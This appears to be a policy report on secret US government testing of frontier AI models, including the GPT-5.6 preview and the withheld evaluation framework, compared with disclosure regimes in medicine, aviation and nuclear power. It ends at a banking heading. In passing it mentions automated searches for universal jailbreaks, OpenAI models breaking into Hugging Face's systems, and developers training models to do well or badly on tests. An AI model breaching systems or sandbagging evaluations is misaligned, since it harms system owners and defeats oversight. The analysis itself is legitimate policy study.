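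The order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. Companies can use it to report flaws that their models find. The government had no such system in 2024. A single collection of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to an attacker, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports concerns that the platform could become a target. It also reports concerns that the organisation handling the reports might not cope with the volume AI can produce.

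### The GPT-5.6 preview

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. The request came before the government's new framework was ready. According to Axios, the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

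OpenAI began the limited preview the next day and published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It treated all three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, as "High" in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. None reached "Critical" in cybersecurity or "High" in AI self-improvement. Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and produce parts of an attack, but in tests they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

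OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a "High" model, and OpenAI said its safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently. It published detailed test results but did not think they called for a restricted release, and it had planned to give everyone access on launch day. The government requested a restricted release but did not publish the findings behind its request, so outsiders could not tell whether it had found a danger that OpenAI had missed, disagreed about the safeguards or wanted more time.

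Accounts also differ on how much control the government had over access. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and that Sam Altman had told employees in a memo that the government was approving customers one at a time. If the memo is right, the government could refuse customers, which is much more control than just being told who they were.

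OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders who needed them. It described the preview as a short-term step towards wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The objection deserves some weight because OpenAI had reason to stay on good terms with the officials reviewing its model, but the company also had a commercial interest in a wider launch.

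GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Google's later restrictions on Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon also lasted 13 days each. A common federal timetable would explain the match, but no published document confirms one, and three cases are too few to rule out coincidence.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed AI risks and so had not prepared for the work or hired the necessary experts. The preview supports his complaint about opacity, but it is weaker evidence that the testing was poor, since a competent team could also have worked in private.

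### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said that the government had finished the framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The official would not describe its contents. The *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, quotes the official's explanation that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

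Companies discussed the framework with officials in Washington the next day. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. Attending the meeting did not commit a company to the scheme, and the government has not published a list of participants. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details, and companies not invited to the meeting did not know what the document contained.

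A few of the framework's terms have leaked. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. This is realistic, since nobody can recall downloadable weights, but it leaves the framework with no way to address a dangerous open model from a developer that does not take part.

Protect Democracy requested the text of the White House AI framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

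Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the names of trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 records.

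| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, privileged communications |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

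The index shows that the partner system was in regular use. Officials sent the 28 messages over 12 weeks, from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview until after that model's general release. The word "cleared" is also closer to Altman's reported description of customer approvals than to OpenAI's statement that it shared the partners' participation. However, some early messages may have been about Mythos 5, which Anthropic restored for a set of US organisations on 26 June.

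The national security ground is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that Freedom of Information Act exemption covers only properly classified information and the official had treated the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified some or all of it since, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the grounds for withholding as of 6 November.

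### Is it a licence in practice?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now effectively licenses frontier models. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

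The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out Conner's argument in more detail. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single decision creates a licence, but Conner argues that together these decisions have the effect of one. The export controls on Anthropic also showed other developers what could happen if they refused a request. OpenAI accepted its restriction two weeks after that order, then waited for what Axios called a green light from the administration before launching broadly.

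The best objection is that companies can lawfully ignore the framework, unlike a licensing requirement. OpenAI also said it was already working with the government, so it may have wanted to cooperate regardless of any threat. And Conner draws on only two cases from June, before officials had finished the framework. The final text might set firm limits on how long a review can last, or let companies leave without consequences.

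Even so, Conner's account fits the GPT-5.6 case well. OpenAI publicly disagreed with the restriction and had a launch ready, but still waited. It probably did so because of the consequences it expected from refusing, although nobody can observe what would have happened if it had launched anyway. The argument is weaker for the framework itself, because judging its legal effect requires the text. If a developer released a covered model without taking part and faced no retaliation, that would be good evidence against Conner's view.

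If the US government insisted on being the only outside tester for 30 days, the British institute would have less time to test a model before release. The institute has kept some access, and it tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in the autumn. Testing by a second government is valuable because that government can publish a finding that the first prefers to keep secret.

Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict such models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would let the government act quickly but require it to defend its decision afterwards.

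### How much needs to be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test itself. A published hacking benchmark could show attackers which methods the NSA considers most useful, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on its tasks. Companies may also show officials more of their weaknesses if they don't expect rivals and journalists to read about them. The US nuclear industry keeps its plants' safety ratings confidential for a similar reason.

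The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and noted that the document was still changing. Officials can revise private rules quickly whenever a new kind of model appears, without reopening a public argument. But they could also publish a provisional version and update it, as the AI companies do with their own frameworks.

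Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Attackers would learn little from the length of a review, the conditions for becoming a trusted partner or the procedure for challenging a designation. These are also the terms that developers and potential partners most need to know.

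Secrecy also makes it difficult to judge how well the reviews work. Suppose 20% of the models that developers submit are too dangerous to release, and the government clears all the others. If its review catches 90% of the dangerous models, about 2% of the models it clears are dangerous. If it catches only 10%, about 18% are. The public sees approved models in both cases and can't tell which review it is relying on.

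Semafor compares AI models to medicines and cars, for which governments don't use secret safety tests. It also suggests that the government doesn't yet have much of a testing process to keep secret. If so, secrecy protects few sensitive methods and mainly prevents outsiders from seeing how little testing takes place.

Other evaluators lose information too. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published their own analysis of around 1,300 transcripts on the same day. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that researchers working to prevent a repeat don't know whether the federal framework tests for this kind of failure. OpenAI's report also shows that a company can explain a serious security failure in detail soon after it happens.

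Favouritism is the other main worry. A trusted partner can fix its systems before its competitors get the model, and may also use the model to develop better products. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration granting early access to its own party's national committee but not the opposition's.

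No published evidence shows that officials have favoured anyone in this way. That is only slightly reassuring, because an excluded company would need to know who was accepted, and why, to show unfair treatment. The government says it is protecting confidential customer lists, but Anthropic named many of its Project Glasswing partners when it announced the scheme, so at least some organisations are willing to be identified.

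To be more open, the government could publish the framework and the number of models tested, designated and delayed, while keeping the benchmark and its raw results classified. When a review led to a restriction, the government could also say which kind of ability caused concern and what would end the restriction. The STREAM standard uses a similar compromise for dangerous details of chemical and biological tests.

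Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties. This would give the reviews a clear legal basis and make them harder to refuse, but the public would still learn nothing from them unless the law also required the government to publish its rules and decisions.

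## Evidence from medicine

American drug companies must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial results to get a medicine approved, whether or not they publish them. Researchers can therefore compare the published results with the nearly complete set held by the FDA. Nobody can yet make this comparison for tests of AI models.

### How 51% became 94%

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) draws on the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants the agency had approved since 1987, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application, specify in advance how they will measure and analyse the outcome, and later submit the raw data. The researchers looked for a journal article on each trial and asked the companies about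 any they could not find.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. A doctor who read every journal article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked positive, including 11 that the FDA had not considered positive.

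Missing trials and misleading articles contributed about equally to the increase. If journals had left out the same 23 trials but reported the others faithfully, 37 of 51 (73%) would have looked positive. The 11 misleading articles account for the rest. Each covered a trial in which the main result that the company had specified in advance was not statistically significant. Nine omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a favourable one.

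The drugs worked better than a placebo, but the journal articles overstated their average benefit by 32%. The benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

Turner and his colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them. They also studied only approved drugs, so their figures don't cover drugs that failed altogether. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found that the problem extends beyond antidepressants, with examples in 40 conditions, involving around 50 treatments.

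### Registration and the duty to report

Doctors could not be suspicious of a trial they had never heard of, although in theory readers should treat a failure to report results as bad news. Registration addresses this problem by creating a public record of a trial before anyone knows its result.

A scandal over the antidepressant paroxetine helped build support for trial registration. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing results that linked the drug to suicidal thoughts in children, according to *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005). The editors of leading medical journals then announced that they would consider trials starting from July 2005 only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials* reported that 12 journals had adopted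 such a rule, partly to stop researchers from revising their hypotheses afterwards. The editors had no legal power, but companies wanted their successful trials in those journals and could not know in advance which trials would succeed, so they had to register all of them.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 added a duty to publish trial results, which registration alone does not require. Whoever is responsible for a covered trial must post a summary of the results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, whether the results are good or bad and whether or not a journal publishes them. The law excludes the earliest human drug trials, and sponsors can get a delay for products that the FDA has not yet approved. A rule clarifying which trials the law covered took effect only in 2017.

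Reporting appears to have improved for newer antidepressants. A follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals faithfully reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, they faithfully reported 11% of negative trials, on a slightly different count from the one above. The journals overstated the newer drugs' average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older drugs. But the newer drugs also had a smaller true benefit, so the articles still exaggerated it by about a fifth.

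Among the negative trials listed in Turner and colleagues' second study, journals faithfully reported six of the eight that have a registry number, but only one of the seven without one. This fits the idea that registration makes a bad result harder to hide. It is weak evidence, though, because the numbers are small and five of the seven unregistered trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits may explain much of the difference.

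### How many sponsors obey the law

The first results under the clarified rule were due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors, the organisations legally responsible for the trials, had reported results on time for 1,722 (41%) and late for 964. They had not reported results for the other 1,523. The share reported on time had stopped improving more than a year earlier.

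DeVito and colleagues found that companies were more likely than universities and hospitals to report trial results on time, with about three times the odds after adjusting for other differences. Sponsors with many trials reported on time far more often than those with few. The US government was the worst type of sponsor, reporting 31% of its trials on time.

The most recent official figure is from a spring 2026 press release, in which the FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The share was 36% in DeVito's 2019 data. This may be an improvement, but the FDA used its own method and did not disclose the period it examined, as King & Spalding points out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

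Even so, a poorly obeyed law may be much better than none. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, as of October 2020, the universities had reported only 1.6% of the trials it examined in line with the World Health Organization's recommendations. Almost all of these trials fell outside the American law. The comparison exaggerates the law's effect, because universities tend to report less than companies, and some of the British trials may have appeared in journals.

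Experts disagree about why trial results go unreported. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that companies were far too often suppressing unfavourable results. Two lawyers, Wicks and Clissold (2026), blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist in their commentary *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The better record of large sponsors supports the lawyers' explanation, since a company with a department for such paperwork is less likely to forget it. However, companies are more likely than other sponsors to leave an overdue trial unreported, as one would expect if some were hiding bad results. The leading AI developers have plenty of staff, so administrative confusion would be a poor excuse for them.

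### What made sponsors report

When a sponsor's result is late, the FDA starts with a preliminary warning and can follow it with a formal notice of noncompliance. If the sponsor still doesn't fix the problem within 30 days, the FDA can seek a fine of more than $10,000 for each day the result is late, or over $3.65 million for a year.

The preliminary warnings appear to work very well. Reshma Ramachandran and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain 58 warnings the FDA sent between 2013 and April 2021, all but one of them about missing results. About 90% of the recipients promptly supplied the information, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says* (2021). The median delay was 22 days, according to Craven's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (2021). Many of these sponsors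 could evidently have reported all along. However, the FDA chose whom to warn, so other sponsors might respond less readily.

However, few sponsors get a warning. Almost 3,000 trials completed between 2017 and early 2021 had no results, so even if all 58 warnings had concerned those trials, they would have covered only about 2% of them. By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 warnings in 13 years. In July 2026, a table on the FDA's ClinicalTrials.gov enforcement page listed eight formal notices and no fines.

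In its reply to a petition from campaigners, the FDA (2024) explained why it enforces the law slowly. No software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential files by hand. To impose a fine, the FDA must prove the violation, and the sponsor can ask for a hearing and then appeal. The FDA refused to commit to 250 warnings a year but agreed to publish every warning it issues, as it has done since December 2023.

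On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried a cheaper approach and sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 companies and researchers. It has also continued to send individual warnings. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October. Duchesnay's letter concerned a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents, and in it the FDA told the company to check its records and submit any results that were due.

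Outsiders have tried to press sponsors to report trial results by naming those with overdue trials. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run from the University of Oxford, ranks sponsors and lists their overdue trials. It was still updating its data in November 2026. Ben Goldacre, who helped develop this approach, called for public audits and individual accountability in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015).

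Naming sponsors seems to have had only a small effect in the one recent campaign with published figures. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, used the Oxford data to press 39 sponsors with many missing results. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Some sponsors improved noticeably, while others did not change or got worse. UAEM gives no figures for similar sponsors it did not press, so the rise may have had another cause.

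Funders have more leverage because they can withhold money. Tidmarsh writes in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that reporting improved after the 2017 rule, particularly for studies funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The threat of losing a grant may explain this, although the NIH could also have given its researchers more help or reminders.

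Sponsors are also more reliable when the FDA has asked for a particular study. The agency often approves a drug on condition that the sponsor does further research. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reports that sponsors completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results. The FDA knows which study to expect, and the sponsor wants to keep selling the drug.

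### What companies said about rejections

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. For decades it generally kept these letters confidential, so the public relied on whatever the company chose to announce.

Peter Lurie and other FDA researchers, who could read the confidential letters, showed in a 2015 *BMJ* paper how unreliable those announcements were. They compared 61 letters sent between 2008 and 2013 with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company had issued no press release, and in another 13 its release gave none of the FDA's reasons. Overall, the press releases mentioned only 14% of the points in the letters.

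Companies left out serious problems as well as minor ones. Thirty-two letters called for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, and for 13 of them the company did not mention this in a press release. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this. Without saying anything false, a company could leave investors thinking that its drug had a small problem when it needed another trial costing millions of dollars.

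In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters from 2020 to 2024, with trade secrets removed. They concerned drugs it had since approved, and much of the information was already in its public review files. The second batch, in September, was more revealing because it included letters about products the FDA had not approved. The FDA also promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. A company that describes a rejection misleadingly can now expect reporters and investors to compare its account with the letter.

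Lurie's study is a good reason to distrust AI developers' summaries of government testers' findings, even if everything in those summaries is accurate. The testers could publish a short statement of their own alongside the system card.

### Drugs with restricted access

The 2007 law that created the duty to report trial results also let the FDA require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for a dangerous drug. The mildest versions only require giving information to patients or doctors. Under the strictest, only certified doctors can prescribe the drug, only certified pharmacies can dispense it, and patients may have to enrol or take regular tests. This resembles trusted access to AI models, except that a government agency sets the conditions for the drug and can change them.

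Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. Since 2006 American patients have had to join the iPLEDGE programme to get it. The doctor registers each patient and confirms each month that any who could become pregnant have had a negative pregnancy test and are using contraception. The patient answers questions about the risks, and the pharmacy checks the iPLEDGE system before supplying at most 30 days of treatment.

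It is unclear how many pregnancies iPLEDGE has prevented. A study in a California health system found that pregnancies during treatment fell from about 3.1 to 2.7 per 1,000 courses when iPLEDGE replaced a looser programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nationally, a 2019 study in *JAMA Dermatology* found that reports to the FDA of pregnancies during treatment peaked at 768 in 2006 and were between 218 and 310 a year from 2011 to 2017. Doctors don't report every pregnancy, though, and the decline may reflect changes in reporting habits or in the number of patients. Neither study shows what would happen with no restrictions.

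The programme's burden is easier to see. Patients can miss doses if they don't complete an appointment, a test and a pharmacy visit within the permitted period. When the programme moved to a new website in December 2021, many doctors and patients could not get into their accounts. The FDA later told the manufacturers to relax some of the rules, including a 19-day wait for certain patients who missed their first chance to collect the drug.

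Clozapine shows more clearly that restrictions can reduce harm. It can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but in rare cases it destroys so many white blood cells that an ordinary infection can kill. From its American launch in 1990, pharmacies could supply it only to patients with recent blood tests. A study of the manufacturer's registry covered 99,502 patients up to 1994 and found 382 cases of the most severe form of this reaction and 12 deaths. At the rate seen before the launch, there would have been about 995 cases and up to 149 deaths. These estimates are uncertain because they came from much smaller groups of patients, but the gap in deaths is large enough that monitoring probably saved many lives.

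The required blood tests also kept some people from getting the clozapine they needed. Patients had to give blood every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six and then every month. Some refused the tests, and some doctors avoided prescribing the drug because of the paperwork. A pharmacy that could not confirm a test result might withhold clozapine, although stopping it suddenly can bring back severe symptoms. A new computer system caused so many problems in November 2021 that the FDA stopped enforcing parts of the programme.

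In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the clozapine programme's requirements were no longer necessary for safe use of the drug. The FDA stopped expecting doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part in February 2025 and formally ended the programme in June. It still recommends blood tests, but it decided that doctors could manage the risk without a central system that blocked prescriptions, and that removing that system would make treatment easier to get.

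The FDA could make this decision because it had decades of evidence about how often and when the reaction occurred. It also took a long time to act on that evidence. Developers have so far lifted restrictions on AI models much sooner, but they have not published comparable evidence that the danger had fallen.

### What carries over to AI

Registration would be the easiest practice to copy. Before testing a model, a developer could file a plan with an outside body, stating the model version, tests, elicitation methods and scores that would count as an adverse finding. If it filed plans for 20 tests and published results for 14, outsiders would know that six were missing, even if the plans were too sensitive to publish. The STREAM reporting standard already covers whether a developer set its conditions in advance, but a dated filing would let others verify that it did.

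Registration would probably constrain AI developers less than it constrains drug companies. A drug trial is hard to run in secret because it involves hospitals and hundreds of patients. A developer can run many AI tests privately in an afternoon, then register only those it expects the model to pass. The outside body would need access to the developer's computing records to catch this. Registration would also have to be limited to tests that inform a decision about release or a risk tier, because developers test models constantly during training.

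The rule that sponsors must report every result also makes sense for AI, but a one-year deadline doesn't, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. A deadline tied to the model's release would be more useful, with a separate one for models that the developer uses only internally.

Someone then has to compare the registered tests with the published results and follow up on the gaps. The American record suggests this person should send many quick warnings, publish them and be able to impose a penalty that sponsors take seriously. A website that names offenders can help find the gaps, but there is little evidence that it closes many by itself.

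Other parts of the medical system depend on conditions that AI lacks. A clozapine tablet sold in 2025 contained the same drug as one sold in 1990, so the old evidence still applied. An AI developer may replace its leading model within months, and even the same model can become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools. A drug company also fixes its trial's main outcome beforehand and the FDA reviews it, whereas AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds and can revise both.

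The FDA had the results of all 74 antidepressant trials because companies could not get their drugs approved without submitting them. Approval did not depend on posting results publicly, and sponsors met the posting deadline for only 41% of trials. An AI disclosure law that relied on rarely used fines could also have low compliance, even if its reporting requirements were well written.

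## Evidence from aviation, nuclear power and banking

Aviation, nuclear power and banking handle bad news differently from medicine. Flight crews report their own mistakes in confidence, and nuclear operators inspect and rate one another in private. The US Federal Reserve, by contrast, publishes estimates of how each large bank would cope with a deep recession and uses them to decide how much capital the bank must hold.

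### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, but it had no system for warning other airlines.

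The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA still pays for most of the system, which takes reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others.

People who report get limited immunity. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days will not face a fine or a suspension, even if the FAA finds out in another way and records a violation. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. A separate regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, stops the FAA from using the reports in enforcement unless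 they concern an accident or a crime.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. They can phone the reporter with questions before they remove all identifying details and destroy the original. The reporter gets back the strip of the form with their name on it, as proof that they reported. Selected reports go into a public database. If a hazard needs attention, NASA alerts whoever can deal with it, but it cannot order a repair. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted cross marking a piece of pavement that pilots should not use.

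The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had taken in more than 2 million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports.

These figures show that people will report mistakes if they trust the system, but not how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but for many reasons. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA also required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

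The reports also can't show how common a hazard is. People who expect the FAA to catch them benefit most from immunity, so the reports probably include too many detectable violations and too few mistakes that nobody else noticed. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that flying has become safer. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to learn, detect weak signals and generate hypotheses, and says it is not for accountability or enforcement.

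### What Boeing did not report

Immunity encourages individuals to admit mistakes, but it gives a manufacturer no reason to reveal a flaw in a product it is trying to sell. The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software (MCAS) that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

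The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut the power. The next crew therefore lacked the information that had saved the previous flight, much as the TWA crew had in 1974.

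Boeing had safety information that neither crew had. In a simulator, one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, whereas federal guidelines assume four seconds. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing withheld this result from the FAA and its customers, and that no rule required the company to disclose it. Boeing also failed to disclose that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

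Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manuals and tried to convince regulators not to require expensive simulator training, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. Such training would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines that already flew older 737s. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines.

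Disclosure to the regulator might not have been enough. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years if Boeing did not change MCAS, as Good Morning America reported. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA already had its estimate by then, but no rule set the level of risk at which an aircraft must be grounded.

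Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that the rules were inadequate if an aircraft model could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

Congress changed the aircraft certification rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about the design and possible failures of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any failure they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic results. The FAA gained more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. It is too early to say how well the disclosure duty works, because manufacturers rarely seek certification for a new airliner.

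### Peer ratings in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, including people from other plants, to inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. It tells the companies' chief executives the ratings in private but does not publish them. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums.

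Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to the involvement of top executives and its harsh confidential reviews. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its other generating units. A manager who expects to hear a poor rating in front of rivals has a strong reason to ask about problems early.

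The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the companies also supported INPO because they recognised that the actions of any one of them affected all the others. A second accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country.

The Price-Anderson Act makes operators depend on each other financially. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". He adds that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

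Operators also gave up little by sharing what they learned. In 1979 most of them had no competitors in the regions where they sold electricity, so they did not lose customers by helping another plant.

In 1980, American nuclear plants produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running constantly at full power. By the early 2000s the figure was about 90%, and emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. The absence of another meltdown is weak evidence of INPO's effect, because such accidents are rare under any system.

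Private criticism has sometimes failed. INPO had complained repeatedly about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania before the NRC shut it down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressured the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, neither INPO nor the NRC noticed that leaking acid was eating into the lid of the reactor vessel. By the time workers found the hole in 2002, the acid had gone through about six inches of steel.

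INPO has never replaced the regulator, the NRC. The NRC licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners, according to GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. Under the regulation 10 CFR Part 21, it also requires plant operators and suppliers to report defects in parts or services that are important to safety.

Suppose a supplier discovers that some of its valves may stick. It has 60 days to determine whether this could create a substantial safety hazard, or it must send the NRC an interim report. If it finds that the defect could create such a hazard, staff have five working days to tell a director or responsible officer, who must notify the NRC within two days and send a written report within 30. The NRC publishes these notices so that other plants can check whether they use the same valves. It can also fine a director or officer who knowingly fails to notify it.

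Part 21 covers nuclear equipment, so it would have been an awkward fit for Boeing's simulator test, but it addresses the same problem. An employee's discovery of a defect sets a deadline and makes a named person responsible for the report. The main weakness is that the company decides whether the hazard is substantial. A company that avoids looking for defects also has less to report, as in the economic models of compulsory disclosure described above.

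### How a stress test sets a capital requirement

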